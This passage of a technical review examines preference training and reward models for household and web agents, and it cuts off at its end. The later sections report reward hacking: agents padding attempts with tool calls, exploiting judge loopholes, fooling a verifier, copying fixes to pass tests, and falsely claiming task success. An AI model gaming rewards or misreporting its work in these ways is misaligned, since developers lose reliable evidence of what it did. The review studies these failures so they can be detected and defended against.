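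One of their examples suggests why the list helps so much. One instruction in the dataset is to pick up the dog from the desk, but the room has only a statue that looks like a dog. A policy given the list can choose "statue", a name the simulator accepts. It can learn to do this from annotated examples, without a reward model.

Feedback was even more important for the low-level actions. In the next table, the subgoal policy is always the SFT version with the list.

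| Source of low-level actions | New rooms | Familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 53.83 | 49.39 |
| SFT policy without feedback | 29.07 | 27.07 |
| SFT policy with feedback | 51.16 | 47.44 |
| EPO policy with feedback | 55.42 | 53.41 |

Reading feedback added 22.1 points in new rooms, and EPO added another 4.3. The EPO policy also learned from actions the agent had tried in the environment, so the new data alone could account for some of EPO's gain. Zhao and colleagues note that in most recorded examples of picking something up, the agent did not have to open anything first. A policy that only imitates these recordings will therefore tend to reach for a pen in a closed drawer without opening the drawer. Comparing EPO with SFT on the agent's own successful actions would show how much of the improvement requires preference pairs.

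### Missing comparisons

Zhao and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy. They could have measured it easily by comparing each top-ranked subgoal with the annotation they had hidden. This would have shown how often the policy was learning from a wrong label, and whether 10% of the annotations is enough to train a good reward model.

The EPO paper also reports no run with plain DPO or with imitation of the top-ranked answers alone, so the improvement over SFT could come mostly from extra examples to imitate, with the rejected answers contributing little. Another useful control would be to imitate the SFT policy's own most probable answers on the unannotated tasks. If this worked as well as EPO, the reward model would be unnecessary here.

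The results in BabyAI's grid world look much more impressive but are harder to interpret. The baseline completed 74.1% of tasks, while EPO completed 97.8% with a tenth of the annotations and 99.1% with all of them. However, only the EPO policies received the environment's feedback, which told them which types of object the agent had observed. This information might account for most of the gain. Hiding 90% of the annotations lowered EPO's completion rate by little more than a point, but without an SFT policy that reads feedback and trains on the same tenth, we can't tell whether the drop was small because of EPO or because the task needs few annotations.

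### The leaderboard result and the explored rooms

In 2024, EPO ranked first on ALFRED's public leaderboard, which uses a separate set of test tasks. It completed 62.35% of the 1,529 test tasks in new rooms, while CAPEAM, the next system in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, completed 50.36%. This lead of about 183 tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

It is also much larger than the validation results suggest. In validation, training the subgoal policy with EPO added 8 completed tasks, and the EPO-trained low-level policy completed 13 more tasks than the fixed program. If these gains add up, the full system would complete about 56% of the validation tasks in new rooms, six points below its test score. The test rooms may have suited EPO better, or the two policies may work especially well together, but Zhao and colleagues report no experiment that explains the difference.

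EPO's lead over other systems may be largely due to its agent exploring each room before the task. The agent starts the task with a map, whereas others, such as Min and colleagues' agent, have to search for objects while carrying it out.

ALFRED's path-weighted score shows this advantage. If an agent takes a longer path than the expert demonstration, the score multiplies its success by the expert's path length divided by the agent's. In new rooms, CAPEAM's success rate falls from 50.4% to 21.6% when weighted, while EPO's falls only from 62.4% to 52.0%. The score almost certainly excludes the steps EPO spends exploring, because EPO's weighted result would be far lower if they counted.

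Zhao and colleagues never tested the agent without prior exploration, but other work suggests that knowing where objects are greatly improves success. Min and colleagues' agent failed roughly a fifth of all tasks in new rooms because it did not find an object, although some of those tasks would have failed later for another reason. The agent in *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a map of the room as it goes. When the researchers removed its ability to combine new views with its earlier memory, its success in new validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%.

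Prior exploration could therefore account for much of EPO's 12-point lead. Researchers could test this by making EPO's agent build its map during the task, or by giving another agent the map from EPO's exploration. Neither test would affect the comparison between EPO and SFT above, as long as both agents used the same map.

### D2PO and its tree search

A later method provides a cleaner test of preference training. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dual Preference Optimization (D2PO) and tests it on its own benchmark, VoTa-Bench, built from ALFRED's data. The agent receives camera images and the overall request, without step-by-step descriptions. It chooses actions such as picking up an egg and does not have to plan each movement.

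Wang and colleagues collect training data through a search in which a policy proposes several actions at each step. GPT-4o rates how much each action contributes to the goal, and the environment returns whether the agent can carry it out. The search weights the two scores equally and continues from the actions that score higher. When a path reaches the goal, the researchers label its actions as chosen and the alternatives to those actions as rejected.

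An error in GPT-4o's ratings does less damage here than an error by EPO's reward model, because only paths that reach the goal produce preference pairs. But the rejected actions in those pairs may also be good. If the agent can take either of two apples, taking the one on the successful path becomes the chosen action, and taking the other may become a rejected one.

D2PO also trains the model to predict the result of an action. In these preference pairs, the chosen answer describes the state that follows the action, such as a plate on the table and a cup in the agent's hand, and the rejected answer describes the state after a different action. The table shows success rates on 646 tasks in new rooms. Its DPO column gives the results of training only on preference pairs of actions.

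| Model | SFT | DPO | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

DPO improved on SFT by 2 to 11 points, and predicting states added another 3 to 5. All the agents see the same kind of images, and all the training data came from the same search, so these gains do not come from giving one agent more feedback to read. The SFT agents learned from fewer examples, about 4,500 compared with 15,000 for preference training. But in a separate test, D2PO stayed ahead when Wang and colleagues increased the SFT data to 15,000 examples and the preference data to 50,000. D2PO's results levelled off or fell slightly at the largest sizes.

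The trained agents planned far better than GPT-4o, the model that rated their actions. In familiar rooms, Qwen2-VL 7B completed 58.1% of tasks after D2PO, while GPT-4o completed 14.4% as an agent. This suggests that a model that plans poorly can still rate actions usefully when the environment confirms which paths reach the goal. EPO has no such confirmation on its unannotated tasks.

Preference training also reduced errors in the order of actions, such as trying to put an object down before picking it up, from 212 to 141 for Qwen2-VL in familiar rooms. Tasks that require stacking objects remained difficult, with success rates of 7% to 14% in new rooms after D2PO.

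### MCTS-EP and imitation of successful attempts

In *MCTS-EP*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) run the comparison that is missing for EPO. They start with SFT on expert demonstrations, then explore the training tasks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy learns to imitate the complete successful attempts found by the search. The search also estimates each action's value, and these estimates are used to build preference pairs for DPO. The improved policy then guides a new search.

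They tested the method in ALFWorld, with text and with camera images, and in WebShop. The next table shows what each stage added. The ALFWorld figures are success rates with camera images, and the WebShop figures are average rewards.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 53% | 0.61 |
| Imitation of successful attempts added | 87% | 0.68 |
| DPO on preference pairs added | 87% | 0.81 |

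In ALFWorld, all of the gain in success came from imitating attempts that worked. DPO shortened the average attempt from 11.8 steps to 9.9 but did not help the agent complete more tasks. Success rates for individual types of task changed slightly, rising from 93% to 100% for cleaning and falling from 91% to 82% for heating.

This makes the lack of an imitation control in the EPO experiments more important. The comparison is imperfect because Xu and colleagues imitate attempts that the environment confirmed as successful, while EPO imitates answers that its reward model merely ranks higher.

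In WebShop, however, DPO contributed almost twice as much as imitation. This may be because a shop has many products that nearly fit the request, so the agent learns more from comparing the right product with a near miss. Despite the ALFWorld result, preference pairs can also help in household tasks, where D2PO showed gains beyond imitation.

The search took four minutes per ALFWorld task on two A100 graphics processors. At that rate, 8,000 tasks would take about 22 days on the same hardware.

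### ALFRED-type tasks in 2026

Researchers now use several tests derived from ALFRED, and their scores are not comparable, as GPT-4o's results show. The trained agents in the table are Qwen2-VL 7B with D2PO for VoTa-Bench and RoboAgent for the other tests. RoboAgent is a 3-billion-parameter model that divides planning into simpler tasks, such as finding an object or describing its state (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026).

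| Test | GPT-4o without training | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| VoTa-Bench, familiar rooms | 14.4 | 58.1 |
| ALFWorld with images | 24.0 | 77.6 |
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 67.0 |
| ALFWorld as text, new rooms | 83.6 | 94.0 |

EB-ALFRED has camera images and more varied instructions. The text version of ALFWorld is close to solved, but there is still considerable room for improvement on the versions with images. MCTS-EP reached 87% with images, which is higher than RoboAgent's result, although the two experiments may have used different settings. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 67.7% on EB-ALFRED without special training, slightly more than RoboAgent, and current models may do considerably better.

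RoboAgent was trained in a similar way to MCTS-EP, and most of its improvement also came from supervised training on its own attempts. After SFT on expert demonstrations, it completed 44.8% of ALFWorld tasks with images. It then attempted the training tasks itself, and the researchers used the simulator's internal data to supply the right answers for the situations it reached. Training on these answers raised its success rate to 73.1%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 77.6%. The method needs no learned reward model, but it needs a simulator that tracks the location and state of every object.

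Reinforcement learning made a larger difference for ERA, another 3-billion-parameter agent. Chen and colleagues rewarded it for completing tasks and reaching subgoals, and penalised actions that the simulator could not carry out. Its EB-ALFRED score rose from 56.0% after supervised training to 65.2%. Its average on the two groups of tasks kept out of training rose from 47% to 60%. The original model completed no tasks when they trained it with reinforcement learning alone.

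Progress has been slower on the full ALFRED benchmark, where the agent also has to move around the room and mark the object to use. ESCAPE completes 60.8% of test tasks in new rooms with step-by-step instructions and 56.0% with only the overall request. EPO reached a slightly higher 62.4% in 2024, but Qian and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and call ESCAPE's result the best so far. In familiar rooms, ESCAPE is slightly ahead of EPO, with 65.1% against 64.8%.

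ESCAPE gets this close without preference training. It takes its module for interpreting instructions from Min and colleagues' 2021 agent, and improves mapping, object recognition and the efficiency of movement. Unlike EPO's agent, it also has to find the objects during the task.

Memory of past feedback also helps agents not trained on ALFRED. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) prompts the language model DeepSeek-V3 to break a request into subgoals as it goes, without step-by-step instructions. In new validation rooms, a version without memory completed 24.7% of tasks. Adding a list of objects seen so far and a record of which actions had worked raised this to 40.2%. The complete system, which also revises its plan after a failure, completed 41.2% of test tasks in new rooms.

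FLARE is an earlier planner that learns from a few examples in its prompt. Wrong plans caused 39% of its failures in tasks whose correct plan had at most seven steps, and 69% in longer tasks. A reward model that can recognise a wrong subgoal could therefore help most in long tasks, but the EPO results do not include a breakdown by length.

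## When the reward model prefers the wrong plan

The accuracy of EPO's reward model is unknown. Other researchers have tested how well general reward models and language models judge the attempts of tool-using and web-browsing agents, and even the best of these judges make many mistakes.

### Plan-RewardBench

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, introduce Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same request and the same tools, and the reward model has to pick the better one. The pairs fall into four families:

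- **Complex planning** (484 pairs). The task needs several steps, and the user sometimes changes the instructions along the way.
- **Error recovery** (361 pairs). A tool fails or returns nothing useful, and the agent should find the cause and change something.
- **Tool irrelevance** (275 pairs). None of the tools can help, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't.
- **Safety refusal** (51 pairs). The agent should refuse a harmful request but not a harmless one.

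The benchmark is meant to be difficult, so most rejected trajectories are hard negatives. About 70% of all trajectories are natural attempts by several language models, including their real mistakes. Another 22% are perturbations, in which a language model takes a high-scoring attempt and worsens one thing in the agent's text, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. The last 8% come from rules that insert a specific fault, such as dropping the user's budget limit. Wang and colleagues also matched the trajectories for length and style, so that a reward model can't succeed by picking the longer one.

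Three language-model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. If the judges disagreed by two points or more, the trajectory went to further review, and Wang and colleagues discarded those that remained unclear. Another language-model judge then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and Wang and colleagues kept only pairs with a consistent result. Finally, two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. This is good evidence that the questions have fairly clear answers, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because kappa here compares the two people with each other and not with the language models.

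The table shows the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly, for some of the 21 models tested. A scalar model scores each trajectory separately, while a prompted judge reads both and picks one. Judges received each pair in both orders because they can favour whichever trajectory comes first. "Hard planning" covers the 73 most difficult planning tasks with several user messages.

| Model | Type | Average | Hard planning | Error recovery | Tool irrelevance | Safety |
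|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | judge | 69.96 | 68.77 | 73.75 | 63.73 | 55.88 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 69.21 | 65.03 | 69.78 | 66.91 | 58.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | judge | 69.07 | 47.53 | 67.31 | 75.55 | 78.43 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 68.54 | 45.82 | 69.39 | 69.73 | 84.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Qwen3) | scalar | 66.46 | 61.44 | 75.35 | 65.45 | 56.86 |
| Llama 3.2 8B | judge | 50.67 | 36.23 | 51.59 | 50.45 | 49.51 |

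The best judge beat the best scalar model by less than a point, well within the margin of error, but the two types differed more in individual categories. On safety, scalar models scored between 49% and 59%, which is indistinguishable from guessing because there were only 51 pairs. On error recovery, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model had the highest score. Wang and colleagues suggest that error messages are an explicit signal that such a model can detect without much reasoning. This is encouraging for EPO-style reward models, whose input includes the environment's feedback.

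GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best on safety and tool irrelevance but no better than chance on hard planning. Part of their lead may come from the labels, since the labelling judges included the closely related models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Long inputs were also a problem, and several models fell below 50% accuracy on those over 32,000 tokens. The drop was steepest for the judges, which have to read two trajectories at once. The longest single trajectory is just under 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter, so few pairs can be this long and the size of the drop is uncertain. When length is measured in turns instead, judges did better than scalar models, with 65.8% accuracy against 52.0% in attempts with more than 30 turns.

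### Needless calls, old instructions and blind retries

Wang and colleagues looked at the pairs that the models got wrong and found several recurring patterns.

Reward models often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. In one pair from the benchmark, a user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, and later asks what would change if the total were 50. Both agents answer correctly, but the one labeled as rejected first uses the calculator to add the three original numbers again. An agent trained with a reward model that has this bias could raise its score by making useless calls.

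Another error is to overlook changed instructions. Suppose a user asks for a washed apple in the fridge but, halfway through, asks for it on the table instead. The weaker models tended to prefer the agent that completed the original plan. They gave credit for the successful actions in its trajectory even though the user no longer wanted the result.

Models also rewarded agents for retrying a failed call without changing anything. In a pair about drawing a rectangle, one agent reads the error message, adds a missing colour value and succeeds. The other agent also fixes its drawing error, but when the tool returns an image header without an image, it repeats the same request and gets the same header. The first agent is labelled as better. In the published excerpt, however, the first agent also gets only a header and tells the user that the image is there, so the label may be less clear-cut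 than it looks.

A long run of helpful turns could hide a safety violation at the end. In one example, an agent helps hospital staff with software faults through a long conversation, and the user then asks for a script to turn off a badge check on the tablets. The preferred agent refuses, and the rejected one writes the script.

Despite these errors, a reward model can still be useful. In a separate test of tool use, Wang and colleagues let an agent make four attempts at each task and had a reward model pick one. Random choices scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1, and perfect choices would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, which is right on 70% of difficult pairs, therefore captured about half of the possible gain over random choice. Llama 3.2 8B, which was near chance on the benchmark, scored 49.4.

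### Judging web agents

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked the simpler question of whether each attempt succeeded. They collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents based on four language models, on tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating an IT system. Six experts labelled each trajectory for success, harmful side effects and pointless repetition. The researchers then compared the judgments of 12 language models with the experts' labels.

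The most important measure for training is precision, the share of attempts accepted by the judge that actually succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and accepted 83.1% of the true successes. For every judge, at least three in ten of the attempts that a developer would keep as good examples were failures.

The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the true successes. In one case, a rule rejected an agent that gave the correct answer, "Acadia National Park", in a full sentence.

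Many of the judges' errors came from believing the agent. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge repeated this claim. In another task, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that it had made the purchase. These errors are a good reason to give a reward model the environment's observations as well as the agent's account. But more input did not always help. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% when it also had a text version of the page.

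Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 15% of failures. If the agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, the judge's precision is about 70%. If the agent succeeds on 10%, precision falls to about 37%, even though the judge's acceptance rates are the same. Its success labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where developers may need them most.

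### When the score rises and success does not

So far the reward model has only picked among existing attempts. Training a policy on its scores is riskier because the policy changes in response to them. Over-optimization occurs when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true success stalls or falls.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans and its score counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a chatbot against the smaller models, and tracked the true score. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized and the original policy, the true score followed these curves:

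$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Both curves rise and then fall, the first peaking at *d* = α/(2β) and the second at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-N, the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so it grows slowly with the number of candidates. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at about 1,400 candidates, but four candidates give 54% of the peak gain and 16 give 79%. A developer who samples a handful of plans is therefore far from the point where adding more would lower the true score, at least with a reward model this good.

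Larger reward models and more training data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. That threshold evidently depends on the task, because ARMAP improved agents in ALFWorld with about 1,600 pairs. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not improve the true score at a given distance, and worked only like stopping earlier.

Random errors alone cannot explain the falling part of the curve, because with ordinary random noise a higher score still means a better candidate on average, despite the winner's curse. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a reward model that overrates every candidate by the same amount. Optimizing against this model does no harm because it still ranks the candidates perfectly. The damage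 comes from errors that favour particular behaviours, such as padding an attempt with tool calls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit during training, but it shows a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related losses to train models of three sizes to summarize forum posts. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the constraint on that movement was weak, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The trained policy's accuracy at ordering the pairs by implicit reward was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. Developers who use EPO would therefore do well to test the agent on real tasks several times during training instead of watching the loss.

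Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. The achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the allowed divergence. Allowing more divergence helps only up to a limit set by the data, and this limit rises very slowly. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula fits their tests with chatbot answers closely, but nobody has tested it on agents.

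### Agents that learn the wrong thing

An agent's reward score and success rate can both rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a trained model that scores camera images against the instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they instead used the simulator's own record of the middle drawer as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, so Robometer caused most of the increase in those failures.

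The usual checks would have missed this, because the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time.

This happens because, in the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives each outcome a probability that grows with the exponential of its reward. Suppose successes score 0.60 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and all other failures 0.10, and β is 0.5. These scores are illustrative, but the starting shares are close to the real ones.

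| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.60 | 17% | 31% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.55 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.10 | 69% | 46% |

Although the reward model ranks success first, opening the wrong drawer still becomes more common because it replaces failures that score much lower. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not rise in the other two. The drawer result also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training on Robometer and 24.2% after.

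Picking up the mug instead of the apple is the same kind of mistake, and an overall accuracy figure for EPO's reward model could hide it in the same way.

In other cases, the success rate itself falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching. Its reward was the sum of points for correct answers, searching, citing sources and using the right format. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Developers had written this reward by hand, but the agent's behaviour resembles the effort bias in Plan-RewardBench, since it collected points for appearing to work hard.

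*PROBE* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with DPO for training a model to provoke other agents into breaking rules, such as the rule that they must ask for confirmation before changing a user's data. A language-model judge supplied part of the reward. During reinforcement learning, the judge's count of violations of this rule rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed program that checked for the same violation confirmed none of them. The DPO-trained versions showed no such rise, probably because DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new behaviour for the judge to score. EPO shares this advantage because its reward model scores the candidates only once. The reward model's errors can still enter the pairs, but the policy can't discover new ones during training.

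A judge's accuracy does not reliably predict whether a policy will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with different judges as the only source of reward. For each known flaw, they multiplied how often the policy produced the bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product. In one comparison on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. However, the researchers had taught the policy to produce the bad answers at known rates because they were otherwise too rare. A developer could apply the same idea to an agent by sampling its typical mistakes and checking which ones the reward model accepts.

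### Flaws that a perfect reward model would inherit

All the errors above come from the reward model or the judge, but the environment's signal can also be wrong. If a faulty program passes its tests, it is labeled "correct", and a reward model that predicts the label perfectly will score it highly. Training on more data will not help, because the model learns the probability that a program passes the tests, not the probability that it is correct. A reward model trained on the rules in AgentRewardBench would have the opposite problem, because it would learn to reject many good attempts.

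Tests that accept wrong programs are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two popular sets of programming tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors do not average out as random noise would, because the same wrong program passes the same weak test every time.

Zhang measured the consequences by training two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises. The versions differed only in the tests used to calculate their reward. One used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a newer set of about 105 per exercise. The weaker original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, about 48% were actually wrong, and the rest failed for reasons other than bugs.

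Yet the version trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new exercises. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was also no higher at the end of training than near the start, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training apparently rewarded the model's old errors without teaching it new ones. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from small models, short exercises and 400 training steps. A stronger agent with more freedom can look for ways to pass the tests, as the Qwen Team's model did when it copied existing fixes.

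Developers need two comparisons to tell the two kinds of error apart. Comparing the reward model's scores with the environment's labels on new tasks reveals only the model's own errors. To find flaws in the environment's signal, developers have to compare the labels with something more reliable, such as stricter tests or a person's judgement.

### Fresh labels and ensembles

A reward model is most reliable on the kind of attempts it trained on, so one remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this with chatbots over four rounds. In each round, they labelled new answers from the latest policy, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.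 Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest round's data. Restarting the policy from its SFT version each round was safest, because a policy carried over from the previous round often did not recover from early mistakes.

WebRL already trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). This would be hard for EPO because its unannotated tasks have no source of new subgoal labels. If labels come from a flawed test, new ones will have the same flaw.

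An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. This removes errors that the models make independently but not those they share, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and half of its variance is common to all the models. Averaging four models lowers the standard deviation to 0.16, and adding more models cannot lower it below 0.14.

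An ensemble of reward models seems worthwhile against noise but is poor protection against a policy that exploits a weakness the models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaging several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell late in training while the reward kept rising. Reward models built from similar language models and trained on the same data will probably share their most damaging errors, such as overrating agents that take many actions.

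### Execution checks and human audits

A program that inspects the final state of the environment is unaffected by how convincing an attempt looks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares such programs with a language-model judge on 120 attempts at computer tasks. The programs' verdicts matched people's on 113 attempts, and the judge's matched on 95. In *CriticHack*, the simulator's record of the drawers showed a failure that was not apparent from the reward model's score. CSO runs each promising action before it enters the training data.

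Someone has to write these checks for every type of task, and an agent can learn to exploit a check that supplies its reward. *Gaia2* (2026) reports an agent that learned to fool the language-model part of a verifier until the developers added another check. So it makes sense to keep some checks out of training and use them only to decide when to stop. If the score rises but the results on the held-out checks don't, the policy has probably begun to exploit the reward.

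The reward model can sometimes be repaired directly. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction did not mention returned to its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can re-render the scene.

People can find both kinds of error, sometimes with a small audit. In *PROBE*, human reviewers examined 207 cases, including 159 that the judge had flagged as violations. They agreed with only 38 of those flags, a precision of 24%. If the precision were 70%, checking 200 accepted attempts would estimate it to within about six percentage points.

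The choice of attempts to check matters more than their number. A random sample from before training consists mostly of obvious failures, which almost any reward model can reject. The trained policy's highest-scoring attempts are the most informative, since any behaviour that the reward model overrates will be concentrated there.

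## Whether a separate reward model is needed

A reward model takes extra work to train, and its mistakes can end up in the policy. To justify one, a developer might make four claims:

1. Judging a plan is easier than producing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples.
2. A model that has learned to judge copes better with new tasks than a policy fine-tuned on the same examples.
3. A reward model can label plans for tasks where the environment gives no final score.
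4. Scoring a candidate costs less than running it.

A developer doesn't need all four. If the simulator is slow, for example, the time saved may be reason enough. But the evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of them are doubtful for EPO's subgoals.

### Judging and producing

A reward model cannot contain more information about the right answers than the data it learned from. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that optimizing a policy against a reward model gives the same result as training the policy directly on the original preference pairs, if the two models can represent the same preferences and training always finds the best fit. Sampling more answers from the policy doesn't change this, because the reward model labels them using only what it learned from those pairs.

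Their experiments, however, favored using a separate reward model. They trained models to summarize forum posts by a direct and an indirect route, using the same preference pairs, starting model and loss for both. For the direct route, they ran DPO on the original pairs. For the indirect route, they trained a reward model on those pairs, used it to score 25 sampled summaries per post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The indirect route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less data.

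Swamy and colleagues think this happens because a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule, and the policy then has to search only among behaviours that satisfy it. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They also tested cases where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the reward model added about one point at most. When they scored summaries by word overlap with one reference summary, it added nothing.

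EPO's subgoals, which consist of an action type and an object, closely resemble two-word summaries. There are probably few enough possible subgoals for a good judge to score them all and return the best one, which would make it a policy. Whole trajectories are harder to produce than to judge. A judge has to recognise that a clean apple is in the fridge, while the agent needs about 50 suitable actions to get it there. Swamy and colleagues expect reward models to help more in such long tasks, but they tested only summaries, and ARMAP's comparison of the two approaches was uneven. The case for a separate reward model is plausible for trajectories but weak for single subgoals.

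### Coping with new tasks

Swamy and colleagues also compared a separate reward model with two scores computed from a policy's own probabilities, one of them DPO's implicit reward. All three learned from the same pairs. The separate reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs and the best at choosing among newly sampled summaries, while DPO's implicit reward was the worst at both. These results favour a separate model, but they don't show that it has a particular advantage on unfamiliar tasks. It may be more accurate in general, and the new samples were still summaries of the same kind of post.

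AgentRM gives more relevant evidence, because its explicit scorer improved best-of-5 results on five of the six tasks missing from its training data. EPO needs less transfer, since its annotated and unannotated tasks come from the same training set, but this helps the SFT policy as much as the reward model.

### What EPO's subgoal scorer can add

Zhao and colleagues trained their subgoal scorer on the same annotated tasks as the policy, starting from the same language model. The scorer therefore has no information about correct subgoals beyond what the policy has. It could still help by learning from wrong answers and by using the unannotated tasks.

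EPO's wrong answers are probably less useful than they seem. SFT already compares answers in a sense, because probabilities add up to 1. Raising the probability of "apple" lowers that of other objects, with the largest drops for those the policy currently rates most likely. EPO creates its wrong answers through random swaps, so many are mistakes the policy would rarely make.

The unannotated tasks contain requests and lists of objects that the annotations don't cover. But the SFT policy can answer these requests too, so the scorer can improve the labels only where it disagrees with the policy's first choice. Suppose they disagree on 10 prompts out of 100. If the scorer is right on five of these and the policy on two, the new labels are three percentage points more accurate than the policy's own answers. If those counts are reversed, the new labels are three points less accurate.

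Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled their number of prompts by adding posts that only the reward model had labelled, but the summaries barely improved. EPO's gain of 4.0 points with a tenth of the annotations is more encouraging, although imitation alone might explain some of it.

The case for a separate reward model is stronger for low-level actions. This model learns from the agent's own attempts, which can reveal facts missing from the demonstrations. For example, they can show that the agent can't reach the mug from a certain position. A developer could also train the policy directly on these attempts, and the reward model would then be useful mainly for actions the agent has not tried.

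### Missing scores and expensive runs

The best reason for EPO's reward model is that the unannotated tasks have no reward function, so methods that learn from final scores can't use them. Sometimes a developer can use a program instead, such as ALFRED's check of the room's final state. A real kitchen has no such check, so a reward model may be the only practical source of labels there.

Scoring also takes little computation. One pass through a 7-billion-parameter model scores a subgoal, while a single ALFWorld attempt can take 50 turns. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, reject running several attempts from every decision point because it would take too much computation in long tasks. However, skipping these attempts can save little when scores have already narrowed the choice. In CSO, running the promising actions increased token use by only about 19%. With a fast simulator, developers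 may well prefer to run more attempts and avoid the reward model's errors.

### Comparing final scores directly

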